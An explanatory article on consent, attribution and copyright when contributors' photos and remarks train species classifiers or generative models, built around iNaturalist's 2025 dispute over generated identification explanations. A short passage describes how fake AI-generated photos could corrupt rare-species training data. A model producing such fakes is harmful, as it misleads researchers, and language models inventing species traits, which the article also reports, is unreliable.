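# Predictive and generative AI: consent, attribution and copyright in the use of people's contributions

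## How do a labelling model and a generative model each use a contributed photo?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers build software from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. People commonly sort the resulting models by their output. A predictive model returns a label, score, ranking or match for its input, such as the name of the bird in a photo, the person a face most resembles, or the court decisions nearest to a lawyer's query. A generative model returns new content, such as an image, a text or a sound. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), the law professor Matthew Sag treats the ability to make new text, art, music and software as the change from earlier systems, which classified their inputs and produced metadata about them.

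Both kinds of model need enormous numbers of examples, many of which come from contributors, the people who upload photos, sounds, text or identifications to a platform. Contributors upload for their own reasons, such as keeping a diary of sightings or getting a plant named, and training is an additional use. That use raises questions of consent (did the contributor agree to it?), attribution (who gets credit, and where?) and copyright (does the law require permission?). Platforms, courts, legislators and contributors disagree about whether the answers differ for predictive and generative models, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a training program does with a photo.

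iNaturalist is a nonprofit website and app where naturalists post photos and sounds of wild organisms and help one another identify them. It trains the models behind its automatic species suggestions on those photos and identifications, according to its *Updates to privacy policy and terms of service*. Suppose a contributor uploads a photo of a European robin on a fence, and other users confirm that it is a robin.

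### The robin in a species classifier

A classifier is a predictive model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, here species. Training it begins with copying photos. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes an early public version of the process. The researchers took 859,000 images from an archive of iNaturalist observations, covering more than 5,000 species, 964 of them birds. They shrank each image to at most 800 pixels on its longer side, and their classifiers worked on squares of 299 by 299 pixels. A computer stores each pixel of a colour photo as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the robin photo at that size is a list of 268,203 numbers.

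The classifier is a mathematical function that turns this list into a much shorter one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains such functions with a simple example. The formula 2x + 5 has a structure (something times x, plus something) and two adjustable numbers, 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. The classifier is a neural network, a type of function that can have billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers call its weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

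What comes out is a probability for each species, and the probabilities add up to 1. Training needs a measure of how bad a given output is, called the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −ln(probability of the right species)

If there are only five species, an untrained model that assigns them equal probabilities gives each one 0.2. After some training, it might give the robin 0.6.

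| | Robin (right) | Dunnock | Wren | Chaffinch | Blackbird | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |
| After some training | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 |

The loss would be zero only if the model gave the robin a probability of 1. It rises steeply as that probability approaches 0, so a model that gave the robin 0.01 would have a loss of 4.61.

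The training program gets from the first row to the second by working out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and then moving the weight a little in that direction. Before it computes probabilities, the network produces a raw score for each species. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is the probability minus 1 for the right species and just the probability for a wrong one. In the first row, the slope is −0.8 for the robin and +0.2 for each of the others, so the step raises the robin's score and lowers the rest. In the second row, the slopes have halved to −0.4 and +0.1. They are close to zero for a photo that the model already labels well, so that photo hardly changes the weights.

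A single photo has little effect on the model's weights. Van Horn and colleagues trained on 32 photos at a time, starting from weights already set by earlier training on ImageNet, a general collection of pictures. But each photo is used many times. According to iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa*, the model behind one generation of its suggestions trained on 27 million photos for 80 epochs, or complete passes through the collection, over about four months. The robin photo would have been used about 80 times. iNaturalist then built a series of monthly releases on top of that model, so any effect the photo had on the weights carried over to those releases.

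The scale has grown since. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) describes a version that covers 112,613 taxa (species and other named groups). A taxon qualifies once it has about 100 photos and 60 observations. A model that gave every taxon equal probability would start with a loss of 11.6.

Two details of this process matter for what contributors are owed. First, a photo is useless for this kind of training without its species name, because the loss is calculated against the right answer. On iNaturalist, that answer comes from the users who agreed on "robin", and they are contributors too, even if they have never uploaded a picture. Second, a photo contains information about the photographer as well as the bird. When Van Horn and colleagues divided the pictures of a species into training and test sets, they kept all of each observer's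 photos in the same set. Otherwise a model could have used a person's camera, location or habitual background as a clue to the species.

### The robin in an image generator

A developer who copies the same photo to train an image generator starts the same way, by downloading it, resizing it and turning it into numbers. The program then degrades the picture, which looks counterproductive.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the procedure for a diffusion model, a popular type of image generator. They rescale the pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. The training program then picks a photo at random, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixes the photo with random numbers:

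noisy photo = √a × photo + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a depends on the noise level. It is close to 1 at the first level, where the robin is practically intact, and close to 0 at the last, where the photo's share of the mixture is under one percent. The model receives the noisy photo and the noise level, and its task is to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error, added up over all the pixel values:

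loss = ‖noise − predicted noise‖²

For example, suppose one pixel value in the robin photo is 0.5, the noise for it is −1, and a is 0.64, which it reaches about a fifth of the way through the thousand levels. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the model predicts −0.5 for the noise, the squared error is 0.25. If it predicts −0.9 after more training, the squared error is 0.01. The program adjusts the weights in small downhill steps, as with the classifier.

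A model that learns to predict the noise in a photo also learns to predict the photo, because the clean pixels can be calculated from the noisy values and the noise. With the poor prediction, the reconstructed pixel is (−0.2 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. With the better one it is (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, much nearer to the true 0.5. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) states that, in general, minimising the error in the noise is equivalent to minimising the error in the clean image. Ho and colleagues could have trained their model to predict the clean image directly, but chose noise because it gave better pictures in early experiments. So "it learns to remove noise" correctly describes the procedure but is slightly misleading about the target, which is the contributor's pixels.

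To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of random noise, not from a photo. The model predicts the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts a small part of that prediction and adds a little new noise. It repeats this until an image remains, which took a thousand steps in the original version. A different starting grid gives a different image. Most people use versions that take a text prompt, which developers train on pictures paired with captions, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes. A user can type "European robin on a fence" and get a picture of a robin that no one photographed.

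The classifier takes the photo as input and learns to output the name "robin", while the captioned generator takes "robin" as part of its input and is trained to reconstruct the photo.

Text generators resemble the species classifier more than the image generator in one respect. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training on a sentence that opens "There are few people" raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". The usual loss is the same negative logarithm, with the next token in place of the species. The model becomes a generator because the system around it repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some image generators also produce pictures token by token. The loss function alone therefore does not show whether a model labels or generates.

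### What stays behind, and what can come out

Both kinds of training make copies. Sag says that companies typically train generative models from locally stored files, and that this copying undoubtedly triggers the copyright owner's right to control reproduction. According to the Copyright Office, developers make copies when they download the works, move them between storage systems, convert formats, make filtered or altered versions, and load them in batches during training. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. Sag and the Office are writing about generative AI, but nearly all of these steps apply to the classifier too, and Van Horn and colleagues took much the same steps with their 859,000 images.

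After training, the weights of either kind of model do not normally contain the photo as a file. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, take up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures in the dataset behind it take up around 80,000 gigabytes. Sag puts the number of captioned images at around 2.3 billion, which works out at less than two bytes of weights per picture, or less than the space for a single pixel. A model that size cannot store every picture, but it could still store a few well. Memorisation, in which a model retains particular training examples and can reproduce them closely, is a real if disputed exception.

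The outputs are where the two part company. Whatever a user feeds to the robin classifier, the answer is a list of names and probabilities. The generator returns a full grid of pixels, which can do a photograph's work: illustrate a field guide, fill a calendar, or turn up on a wildlife site as a false record. (Some models do both jobs, which complicates any rule based on the type of model.)

### Training, retrieval and reference

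People arguing about AI and photos often confuse three things a system can do with a picture. One is training, which, as described above, changes the model's weights, after which the model can run without the photo.

Retrieval uses a photo without changing the model's weights. The system keeps the photo in a database, or fetches it from a website, and uses it when somebody asks a question. An app that shows the contributor's robin next to the words "European robin, 60%" is retrieving the picture, while a classifier supplies the label. Generative systems can also look up relevant material and pass it to the model along with the user's request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The Copyright Office notes that this also involves reproducing the works. The difference matters to contributors because a retrieved photo is still a distinct file with a known origin. The platform can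 print the photographer's name under it and later take it down, which it can't do with the slight shift that training on a photo makes to a few billion weights.

A reference is a picture that a user gives a generator along with a request such as "put this robin in the snow". *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) lists restoration, editing and image-to-image translation among the uses of diffusion models, and *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) mentions colouring a black-and-white picture, filling in a missing region and extending a picture past its edges. Most of a reference photo can survive in the result, even though the photo may never have been in the training data. A generated image that closely resembles somebody's photo is therefore poor evidence about training until one knows what the user supplied. The Copyright Office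 takes this into account when it infers that a work exists in the weights if the model can reproduce it without anyone providing the expression from outside.

Some developers let a user submit several pictures of, say, a pet, and then generate new scenes with that animal in them. To the user, this feels like supplying a reference, but if the system fine-tunes the model on the pictures, it trains the model further and changes its weights.

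### Who owns the photo, and who may use it

Copyright gives the owner of an original work, usually its author at first, exclusive rights. In the United States, these are the rights to reproduce the work, distribute copies, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works, which are adaptations such as translations or abridgements. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes the copyright unless a legal exception applies.

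Copyright protects original expression, which in a photo means choices such as the framing, the light and the moment. It does not protect facts, so anyone may repeat that the bird is a robin and that it sat on a certain fence on a certain morning. iNaturalist tells its users this, and adds that it is not entirely clear whether an observation record, as distinct from the attached photo, is intellectual property at all. It assumes that the record is, because a contributor may add a written description. A classifier outputs a species name and a number, which contain nothing that the photographer's copyright protects, although producing them involved copying the whole photo.

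People who upload a photo usually keep their rights to it. Under iNaturalist's *Terms of Use*, as revised in 2023, contributors keep whatever rights they had and grant a licence, which is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. iNaturalist, like many sites that host other people's work, has two such licences, and people easily confuse them.

The platform licence is the permission contributors give the site itself by accepting its terms. iNaturalist's licence lets the site copy, alter and publish what people upload, but only to show, share and publicise their observations and journals through the site, and to advertise the uploads or iNaturalist elsewhere, such as on social media. The licence is non-exclusive, so a contributor can still sell the same photo to a magazine.

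A public licence offers everyone the use of a work on stated conditions. Creative Commons, a nonprofit organisation, publishes the best-known set. iNaturalist's default is the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial licence (CC BY-NC), which lets anyone use the photo without asking as long as they credit the contributor and do not use it commercially. Contributors can choose looser terms, up to a complete waiver called CC0, or withdraw the offer and mark the photo "all rights reserved". Withdrawal does not affect people who have already used the photo under the earlier licence, or the platform licence, which comes from a separate clause.

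iNaturalist contributors can pick a licence for their observations, photos and sounds, but not for the comments they write under other people's observations. In a 2026 thread on the site's forum, *Comment licensing*, a user asked whether all comments were CC BY-NC by default. Another user thought so, but nobody who replied was sure.

A licence is one way to use somebody's work lawfully. The main alternative in the United States is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide case by case, and the party who did the copying has to prove that it was fair. The statute names four factors for them to consider:

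1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together in light of copyright's aims. Knowing Machines' *Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code* (updated in 2025), written for people who have found their own work in a training set, explains that if a use qualifies as fair use, it is lawful without consent, credit or payment. The attribution and noncommercial conditions in a contributor's CC BY-NC licence then impose no duty under copyright, because the user does not need the licence.

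## Why did iNaturalist's contributors accept a species classifier but object to generative AI?

iNaturalist released its species classifier, a feature it calls computer vision, in 2017. It trained the model on contributors' photos, and few of them complained. In June 2025 it announced that it would use generative AI to explain the classifier's suggestions. The announcement drew hundreds of comments, many of them furious, and some people deleted their accounts. Both projects came from the same nonprofit and relied on the same community, so the case is a good place to look for what people think generative AI changes.

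### What goes into the classifier

When someone uploads a photo, the classifier suggests species, and the user can choose one or a broad group such as "Plants". Other members then confirm or correct the identification, so people can overrule the classifier. Once members agree on a species, the observation becomes "research grade" and can go to scientists, according to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* (2025).

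The January 2026 version of the model covered 112,613 taxa, and iNaturalist (2026) listed an update in May with over 1,300 new ones. By July the website's model had reached version 2.30, and iNaturalist (2026) put a slightly simplified copy in its phone app.

The classifier's current accuracy is harder to determine. iNaturalist tests each release on 1,000 random research-grade observations from each group of organisms, all excluded from the training data. For the January release, it published the results as a bar chart without stating an average. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* gives an average of 90.7%, but that was in 2024, when the model covered 94,758 taxa. The test is also probably easier than identifying ordinary uploads, because research-grade observations are ones that people managed to identify.

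iNaturalist takes at most five photos from any one observation. It prefers observations where the community agrees on the name but does not insist on them, as iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* (2024) explains. It also appears to train on photos whose owners have marked them "all rights reserved". In iNaturalist's *inatVisionAPI*, a page that accompanies its code, the organisation gives its policy on such photos as one reason for keeping the full models private. That reason would make little sense if the training set left those photos out. The public gets only small models that cover about 500 taxa.

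It is not obvious what permission covers training. The platform licence does not mention it, but the Privacy Policy does. When iNaturalist added that statement, it said it wanted to make its existing practice clear. Nobody objected in the comments under the notice, which were a thank-you and a question about how to change a password.

### Early questions about opting out

A few contributors did ask to be left out of the classifier's training. In a forum thread called *Option not to train the AI?*, one user saw no need for an opt-in, because iNaturalist was doing nothing "nefarious or unethical or even controversial" with its model. The user contrasted it with IBM's facial recognition, which raised a clear privacy problem. But the same user thought it might be "a bit of a stretch" to interpret the platform licence as covering training when a photographer had reserved all rights.

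People worried more about outside use of the data. Jakob, in *Use of iNaturalist data to train AI / computer vision*, cited a Smithsonian Magazine article about two image recognition products. Google had partly trained Google Lens on iNaturalist data, and a contractor had used the data for an app to help the US military identify vipers and inedible fungi. Jakob asked the staff whether iNaturalist restricted or took part in such projects. Another user asked whether photos would be removed from a training set if their owner switched to a stricter licence.

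The answer came from a user, not a staff member, who doubted that iNaturalist could control any of this. Anyone can download the open dataset of iNaturalist photos that Amazon hosts. The user believed that a stricter licence would keep a photo out of later releases but would not affect existing copies.

### A photo search that drew little protest

In June 2024 iNaturalist launched a demonstration called *Search iNaturalist Photos With Text*. Users could type "a bird eating fruit" and get matching pictures from a sample of 10 million. The search used CLIP, a vision-language model (one that relates pictures to text). OpenAI had trained CLIP on captioned images from elsewhere, and iNaturalist did not train it further on its own data. CLIP only ranked existing photos, so it was a predictive model in this setting.

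Most of the comments were positive. One user who objected to machine learning that generates media had already used the search to find photos and pass them to experts. Another asked about the environmental cost and where the training images came from. A staff member estimated that preparing the 10 million photos had emitted 3.8 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as driving 4.3 miles. The staff member answered the question about the images by linking to OpenAI's paper, which satisfied the user. Nobody pressed the question of whether the people behind those images had agreed to their use.

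In the same announcement, iNaturalist said it wanted to build vision-language models "trained on iNaturalist images and remarks" that would explain why the classifier suggested one species and not another. One commenter expected this to be "game-changing" but worried that the new model would learn to justify the classifier's mistakes. The plan, including the training, had therefore been public for a year before it became controversial.

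### The Google grant

On June 10, 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from the Google.org Accelerator: Generative AI, a programme of Google's philanthropic arm. The money would help build a tool to explain species identifications, which the existing classifier did not do, with a working demonstration by the end of the year. iNaturalist gave few details. Scientific American inferred from the announcement that the tool would synthesise tips from members' text comments. Google wrote more directly that iNaturalist would be "converting thousands of identification remarks into natural language explanations", in a description that a user quoted near the start of the forum thread *What is this*.

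The new tool changed whose work iNaturalist would use. The classifier learns from photos and the species names people attach to them. The new tool would use the comments identifiers write to one another, such as an explanation that a frog is a striped rocket frog because its white stripe runs from the eye to above the leg. Contributors can choose a licence for their photos but not for their comments, though iNaturalist's 2023 terms put everything people post, including text, under CC BY-NC unless they specify otherwise.

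Contributors had also written their remarks as conversation, not as reference material. One user in *What is this* had just called the rose *Rosa multiflora* "evil, treacherous, and creepy", and wondered whether this would now influence an official description.

The staff responded quickly, adding to the announcement on June 11 that they would drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, harmed data quality or had outsized environmental impacts. They also promised that Google would get no special access to contributors' data. In iNaturalist's *What is this* thread, Scott Loarie, the executive director, apologised for the communication. He wrote that iNaturalist owed Google only a demonstration, that the staff were listening to requests such as an opt-out, and that they would not put "AI generated slop" on the site.

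Many people were not reassured. A user in *What is this* found it hard to trust the staff, because they had described a specific generative feature in the blog posts but seemed to back away from it in the forum posts. Another kept asking whether generated explanations were still the plan.

Deleting an account was the only form of refusal that contributors fully controlled, but it also deprived everyone else of their records. A botanist on the forum gave the example of *Euphorbia duckei*, a plant with only three records in the global biodiversity database GBIF. Two came from a single iNaturalist user, and deleting that user's account would have removed all the photos of the plant in its habitat.

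### Which objections depend on the model being generative?

In *What is this*, one opponent of the plan wrote that critics of generated descriptions had never opposed image recognition or tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This user said the critics opposed software that writes explanations for people. Another user objected that AlphaFold generates 3D models. A third answered that it predicts one result for each input, and that ordinary modelling software turns the numbers into pictures. The exchange did not settle what counts as generation, but it shows that at least some contributors objected to written explanations by AI and not to AI in general. The other objections relate to those explanations to varying degrees.

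Contributors objected mainly because of hallucination, a generative model's tendency to state falsehoods fluently. One user asked two language models to describe *Procambarus elegans*, a rare crayfish. The first described a much more common species under the rare one's name, and the second invented colours and claw shapes. Neither expressed any doubt. The test is limited evidence about iNaturalist's tool, which would have been given real remarks to work from, whereas these models answered from memory. It still illustrates how generated errors differ from a classifier's. The next identifier can reject a wrong label, which is only a name on a short list, but a wrong explanation comes with reasons, and someone who knows better has to argue with each of them. One user in *What is this* expected this extra work.

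Contributors' fear for their expertise was only partly about generative AI. A prolific identifier took the grant to mean that Google trusted AI more than it trusted identifiers. A visual artist who had joined a few weeks earlier, and whose livelihood generative AI had damaged, would always rather learn from a person. This artist also did not object to other kinds of AI. The classifier already combines the work of thousands of people into a result that names none of them, but people still write the explanations, and their names appear next to their reasoning. Much of what a summary would use is fact, which copyright does not protect. Identifiers mainly stood to lose credit and standing, and a tool that linked each tip to its author could restore some of that.

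People can ask to opt out of uses that involve no generative model. A member of nine years complained that the June 11 update had ignored the many people who wanted to opt in or out. Some of the same people accepted that a licence limits what they can refuse. A user in *What is this* wanted a choice about generative AI, but saw no point in blocking one scientific partner while keeping a licence that lets anyone reuse the data. That reasoning could also apply to remarks under CC BY-NC, at least for a noncommercial tool that gives credit.

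Contributors later objected to a predictive model that came from outside iNaturalist. In the 2026 thread *Can I use iNaturalist AWS Open Data to train commercial AI model?*, a developer wanted to use iNaturalist photos to train a model that would identify animals in drone pictures and help to count them. The model would have produced labels and its stated aim was conservation, but most of the replies were hostile. One user called such uses "commercial theft". Another refused consent and said that nobody on iNaturalist trains AI on observations without the observer's permission. iNaturalist does not follow that rule for its own classifier, so some of the people who accept the classifier may not know how it is made.

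The developer had already run into a clause that iNaturalist has added to its Terms of Use. It forbids users to train any machine learning model on iNaturalist data for commercial purposes, and does not distinguish between predictive and generative models. The clause may not apply to every copy of the data. One user read the terms as covering only the website, apps and other services that iNaturalist operates, which would leave the copy of the photos on Amazon subject only to each photo's own licence.

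Critics also objected to AI's use of energy and water, its electronic waste and the mining of rare metals. These effects depend on a model's size and how heavily people use it, and a small text generator can use fewer resources than a large classifier. But the models that write good prose are very big, so in practice the objection applies mostly to generative AI. The concern was not new, as a reply in *What is this* linked to an older discussion of whether iNaturalist's use of AI was damaging the planet.

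Some users distrusted Google and feared that it would lay claim to their data, a concern unrelated to the type of model. Loarie answered that iNaturalist had long depended on similar support from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and that such donors get nothing back except "some of the glow". One user who urged iNaturalist to consider abandoning the project still thought this complaint was misplaced, because Google already indexes the site's images.

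Ande Peersen, a researcher at the University of Montana, has studied the controversy through online comments and interviews with 34 people on four continents who produce or curate biodiversity data. Peersen's *Governing or Destroying the Commons?* reports preliminary findings, including objections to energy use, profiteering from data, the lack of an opt-out and the erosion of trust between staff and users. All four objections could also be raised against a model that isn't generative. Peersen also found cautious optimism about using AI to identify species, inform policymakers and secure funding. The interviewees and forum posters are not a representative sample of iNaturalist's more than 3.7 million users, so nobody knows what share of contributors objected.

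### The case for the project

The project's defenders pointed out that the classifier often offers two or three plausible species and no way to choose between them. Identifiers know how to choose, but their explanations are scattered across some 250 million observations, where few people besides the original observer will read them. Volunteers in southern Africa had tried to collect these explanations by hand, but one of them, replying to iNaturalist (2025), reported that the collection was impossible to curate. Several critics wanted a wiki instead. A defender in *What is this* liked the idea but asked who would write the pages for less common species, when many observations wait years for any identification.

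Defenders also thought critics were holding the new tool to a standard that nothing else on the site met. A user in *What is this* pointed out that the classifier makes mistakes too, and people keep it because it helps more than it hurts. Printed field guides also contain errors. iNaturalist had promised only to build a demonstration and to drop it if it failed, and defenders thought a trial would settle questions that forum users could only speculate about. They also thought that if the tool linked to the remarks it used, it could bring identifiers more readers and credit.

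The remarks were public, and contributors wrote them to teach, so a tool that passes those lessons on to more learners is closer to that purpose than most uses of training data are.

### From generated summaries to voted tips

iNaturalist released the demonstration on December 3, 2025, under the name ID Summaries. By then it had changed the terms of participation. Instead of drawing on everyone's text and letting people opt out, iNaturalist began with its own staff's remarks and then asked experienced identifiers whether it could use theirs. Four staff members and 28 volunteers took part. iNaturalist also trained no new model. It gave the remarks to an existing one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for short summaries.

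The 32 participants had written 1,269,580 remarks and comments. iNaturalist discarded the very short ones and those on observations without a species-level identification, which left 182,287. It then kept only species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people, which left 44,049 remarks on 173 species. The demonstration covered the top 150. The defenders had hoped for help with obscure species, but the method required many existing explanations of each species. It would have covered more of the obscure species if it had used remarks from the whole community.

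Users liked the links from each summary to the remarks behind it more than the summaries themselves. A preview about the monarch butterfly made the same point twice and used terms such as "subterminal" that beginners would not know. Geography was also a problem, because one participant's remarks on the common garter snake described the red-headed form of coastal California, and the species looks quite different on the east coast. Several people asked why the site needed a language model to rewrite the remarks when it could simply find them. One identifier wrote that every claim about AI being better or faster lowered their motivation to identify anything.

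In early 2026 the staff changed course and announced, in iNaturalist's *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* thread, a search system that would help people find useful remarks "without summarizing or altering" them. They attributed the change to what they had learned from the demonstration, but did not say how much of that was about the quality of the summaries and how much was about the opposition.

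iNaturalist released the resulting tool, Identification Tips, in June 2026. It keeps the purpose of the original plan but doesn't use generated text. Members nominate remarks they find helpful and vote on them, and each tip links back to the original observation. In iNaturalist's *New search and sort tool for identifying* thread, a staff member confirmed that no AI selects the remarks, though the team may later try a predictive model to sort them. The main complaint was that the tool accepts only text attached to an identification, while identifiers often explain their reasoning in a separate comment after somebody asks.

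The closest thing to an opt-out that came out of the dispute is a limited control over identification tips. According to iNaturalist's *How to use Identification Tips*, contributors can at any time remove the nomination from a remark they wrote. The remark stays on the site, where established members can still find it by searching remarks that nobody has nominated. Removing the nomination does not affect whether iNaturalist trains its classifier on the contributor's photos and identifications.

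### Generated photos in the records

Contributors have another reason to treat generative AI differently, regardless of who trained on their work. An iNaturalist photo is evidence that an organism was in a certain place on a certain day, and a generated picture can fake that evidence.

In a 2026 letter, scientists at Cornell and Manchester Metropolitan University warned that AI-generated and AI-enhanced images could compromise citizen-science databases, which researchers use to study where species live and how they behave. *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, 2026) reports that the letter cites several examples caught by moderators. The scientists do not know how common the problem is, because some or even many fakes may go unnoticed.

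False records can also damage the classifiers that contributors rely on. A model trained on fake photos learns features that the species does not have, and its suggestions may then lead honest users to make more false records. Rare species are the most vulnerable because they have few photos. A taxon can enter iNaturalist's classifier with about 100 photos, and one observation can supply five of them, so one convincing fake observation could make up 5% of the taxon's training photos.

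iNaturalist does not accept AI-generated images as evidence. In October 2025, the month in which it set out its plan for the summaries, iNaturalist (2025) added ways for users to flag them.

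## Does consent to one use carry over to the other?

iNaturalist trained its classifier for years before it proposed to generate explanations. Most contributors had accepted the site's terms but never explicitly agreed to either project. One could respond to the 2025 protests by arguing that contributors had already let the site train one model on their work and so had no grounds to refuse another. The strength of that argument depends on what they had consented to.

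### What valid consent requires

Ethicists and lawyers commonly set four conditions for valid consent. People must know what they are agreeing to (informed), agree to that particular thing (specific), be able to refuse without unfair consequences (free), and be able to change their minds (revocable). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has similar conditions and also requires a clear affirmative act, so a pre-ticked box does not count.

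It is easier to tell people what their photos will be used for when the model is a species classifier than when it is a general-purpose image generator. "We will use your photo to teach the site to recognise species" covers nearly everything the classifier can do, and contributors see it working whenever they upload. Developers of an image generator cannot give such a complete description, because they cannot list what users will ask for.

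The other three conditions are hard to meet with both kinds of model. People who accept a site's terms accept all of them at once, so their consent is hardly specific. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compare such agreements to software licences that bury the details in legal language, so that ordinary users do not know what they have accepted. People are not entirely free to refuse if refusing means abandoning ten years of records. Consent is also hard to revoke once a model of either kind has been trained, because nobody can easily remove a photo's effect on it.

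By these standards, iNaturalist's contributors tolerated the classifier more than they consented to it, so there is little consent to carry over to a generative model. This is also a problem for contributors who think only generative AI needs their permission, because the classifier fails most of the same conditions.

### The argument from a broad licence

Those who think consent carries over can point out that both kinds of training begin with the same copying. If the wrong to a photographer is the use of a photo without permission, then a photographer who permits its use in training a classifier has little reason to object to its use in training a generator. The two models differ later, in their outputs. But when a generated robin resembles no particular photo, it is hard to say how the generator has used any one photographer's work more than the classifier did.

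They can also appeal to the licence. A contributor who chooses a public licence has accepted that strangers will use the photo for purposes the contributor will never hear about, and one who chooses CC0 has agreed in advance to uses they might not expect.

In the established medical practice of "broad consent", patients who give tissue to a biobank agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet. So consent can be valid without a list of uses. However, an ethics committee usually reviews the new studies, and donors can usually withdraw any remaining tissue. A photographer who picked a public licence from a menu in 2010 has no committee to review new uses and cannot withdraw the licence from people who already have the photo. The biobank comparison therefore supports open-ended consent with supervision, which public licences do not provide.

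### Context, reciprocity and surprise

The best-known theory on the other side is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She holds that people share information within settings that have their own norms, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. *Context Reasoner* (2025) lists five things that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared. For example, a hospital may send anonymised patient records to researchers on condition that the patients consent.

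*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to AI assistants that remember past conversations. A user who mentions an illness while asking for health advice has not agreed to have it appear in a professional context, even though the same assistant already has the information. On this view, moving data to a new setting can be unacceptable even when access to it is lawful.

The photographer in the robin example sends the photo to other naturalists on the understanding that they will help identify the bird and give credit. A classifier on the same site uses the photo in the same setting and for the same purpose. A company that takes the photo to train an image generator changes both the recipient and the conditions. So far, the theory supports the contributors who accepted the classifier but not the generator.

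But a company that takes the photo for a commercial classifier also changes the recipient and the conditions. Under iNaturalist's own plan to generate explanations, the remarks would have stayed on the site where people wrote them. By the standard of contextual integrity, contributors have a reason to object when their work leaves its setting, and the type of model matters only as far as it affects whether that happens.

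The theory also doesn't fully fit these cases. It concerns information about people, not animals such as robins. Photo-sharing sites also had no settled norms about AI training in 2010, because hardly anyone was doing it. For new practices, Nissenbaum asks whether a flow of information serves the purposes and values of its setting, and people can disagree about that, as they did over iNaturalist's explanations.

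Reciprocity is a simpler consideration. A species classifier gives contributors something back, because someone who uploaded photos of robins last year gets help identifying a warbler this year. A generator may instead compete with its contributors, as when publishers replace illustrators with a system trained partly on their pictures. Where this contrast holds, it is a good reason to treat the two uses differently, but it doesn't always hold. A classifier can take over the work of the experts who labelled its training photos, and a hobbyist may enjoy using an image generator and lose nothing to it. What contributors get back depends on who owns the model and who can use it, as well as on its output.

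The last argument is that early uploaders could not have consented to generative AI because they could not have foreseen it, but this would also rule out consent for much of the classifier's training data. Diffusion models did not exist in a useful form in 2010, but somebody who posted a photo that year would not have expected an accurate species classifier either, and iNaturalist released its own only in 2017. To separate the two uses, the argument has to add that the generative use is harmful, and the objection then rests mainly on that harm.

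### What people say when asked

There is little survey evidence on whether the public separates the two uses. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. After filtering, they had answers from 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI).

| | Against training without consent | In favour |
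|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 4% |
| Practitioners | 64% | 31% |

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data helps their research and careers. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 60–70% of respondents were in Europe, so the figures do not represent any country's population. The more important limitation here is that the question was about AI models in general, and many respondents probably had chatbots in mind because the survey concentrated on language technologies. A better test would be to describe the same photo to everyone, tell half that it will train a classifier and half that it will train a generator, and compare their answers.

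More than half of the public respondents used chatbots, and 90% opposed training without consent, so at least four in ten did both. Getting a useful tool in return did not persuade those people that companies could train without asking.

### When the photos show people

Face recognition, which is predictive, has caused some of the worst disputes over consent to training. This suggests that the need for consent does not depend on whether a model is generative.

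In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of nearly a million photos of people, annotated with facial measurements, skin colour and estimated age and gender, to help researchers make face recognition more accurate across different groups of people. The photos came from a set of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos, all under Creative Commons licences, that Yahoo had published in 2014. In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had not told the photographers or the people in the pictures that it was using them. One photographer, who had more than 700 photos in the collection, said the people in them did not know about this use. IBM offered to remove photos on request but did not publish a list of those it had used, so photographers could not easily find out which ones to ask about.

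Creative Commons responded that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. Illinois has a better tool, a 2008 law that requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting the geometry of their face. Illinois residents sued IBM under that law in January 2020, and in September a federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed. By then IBM had stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling rather than the dispute over the dataset.

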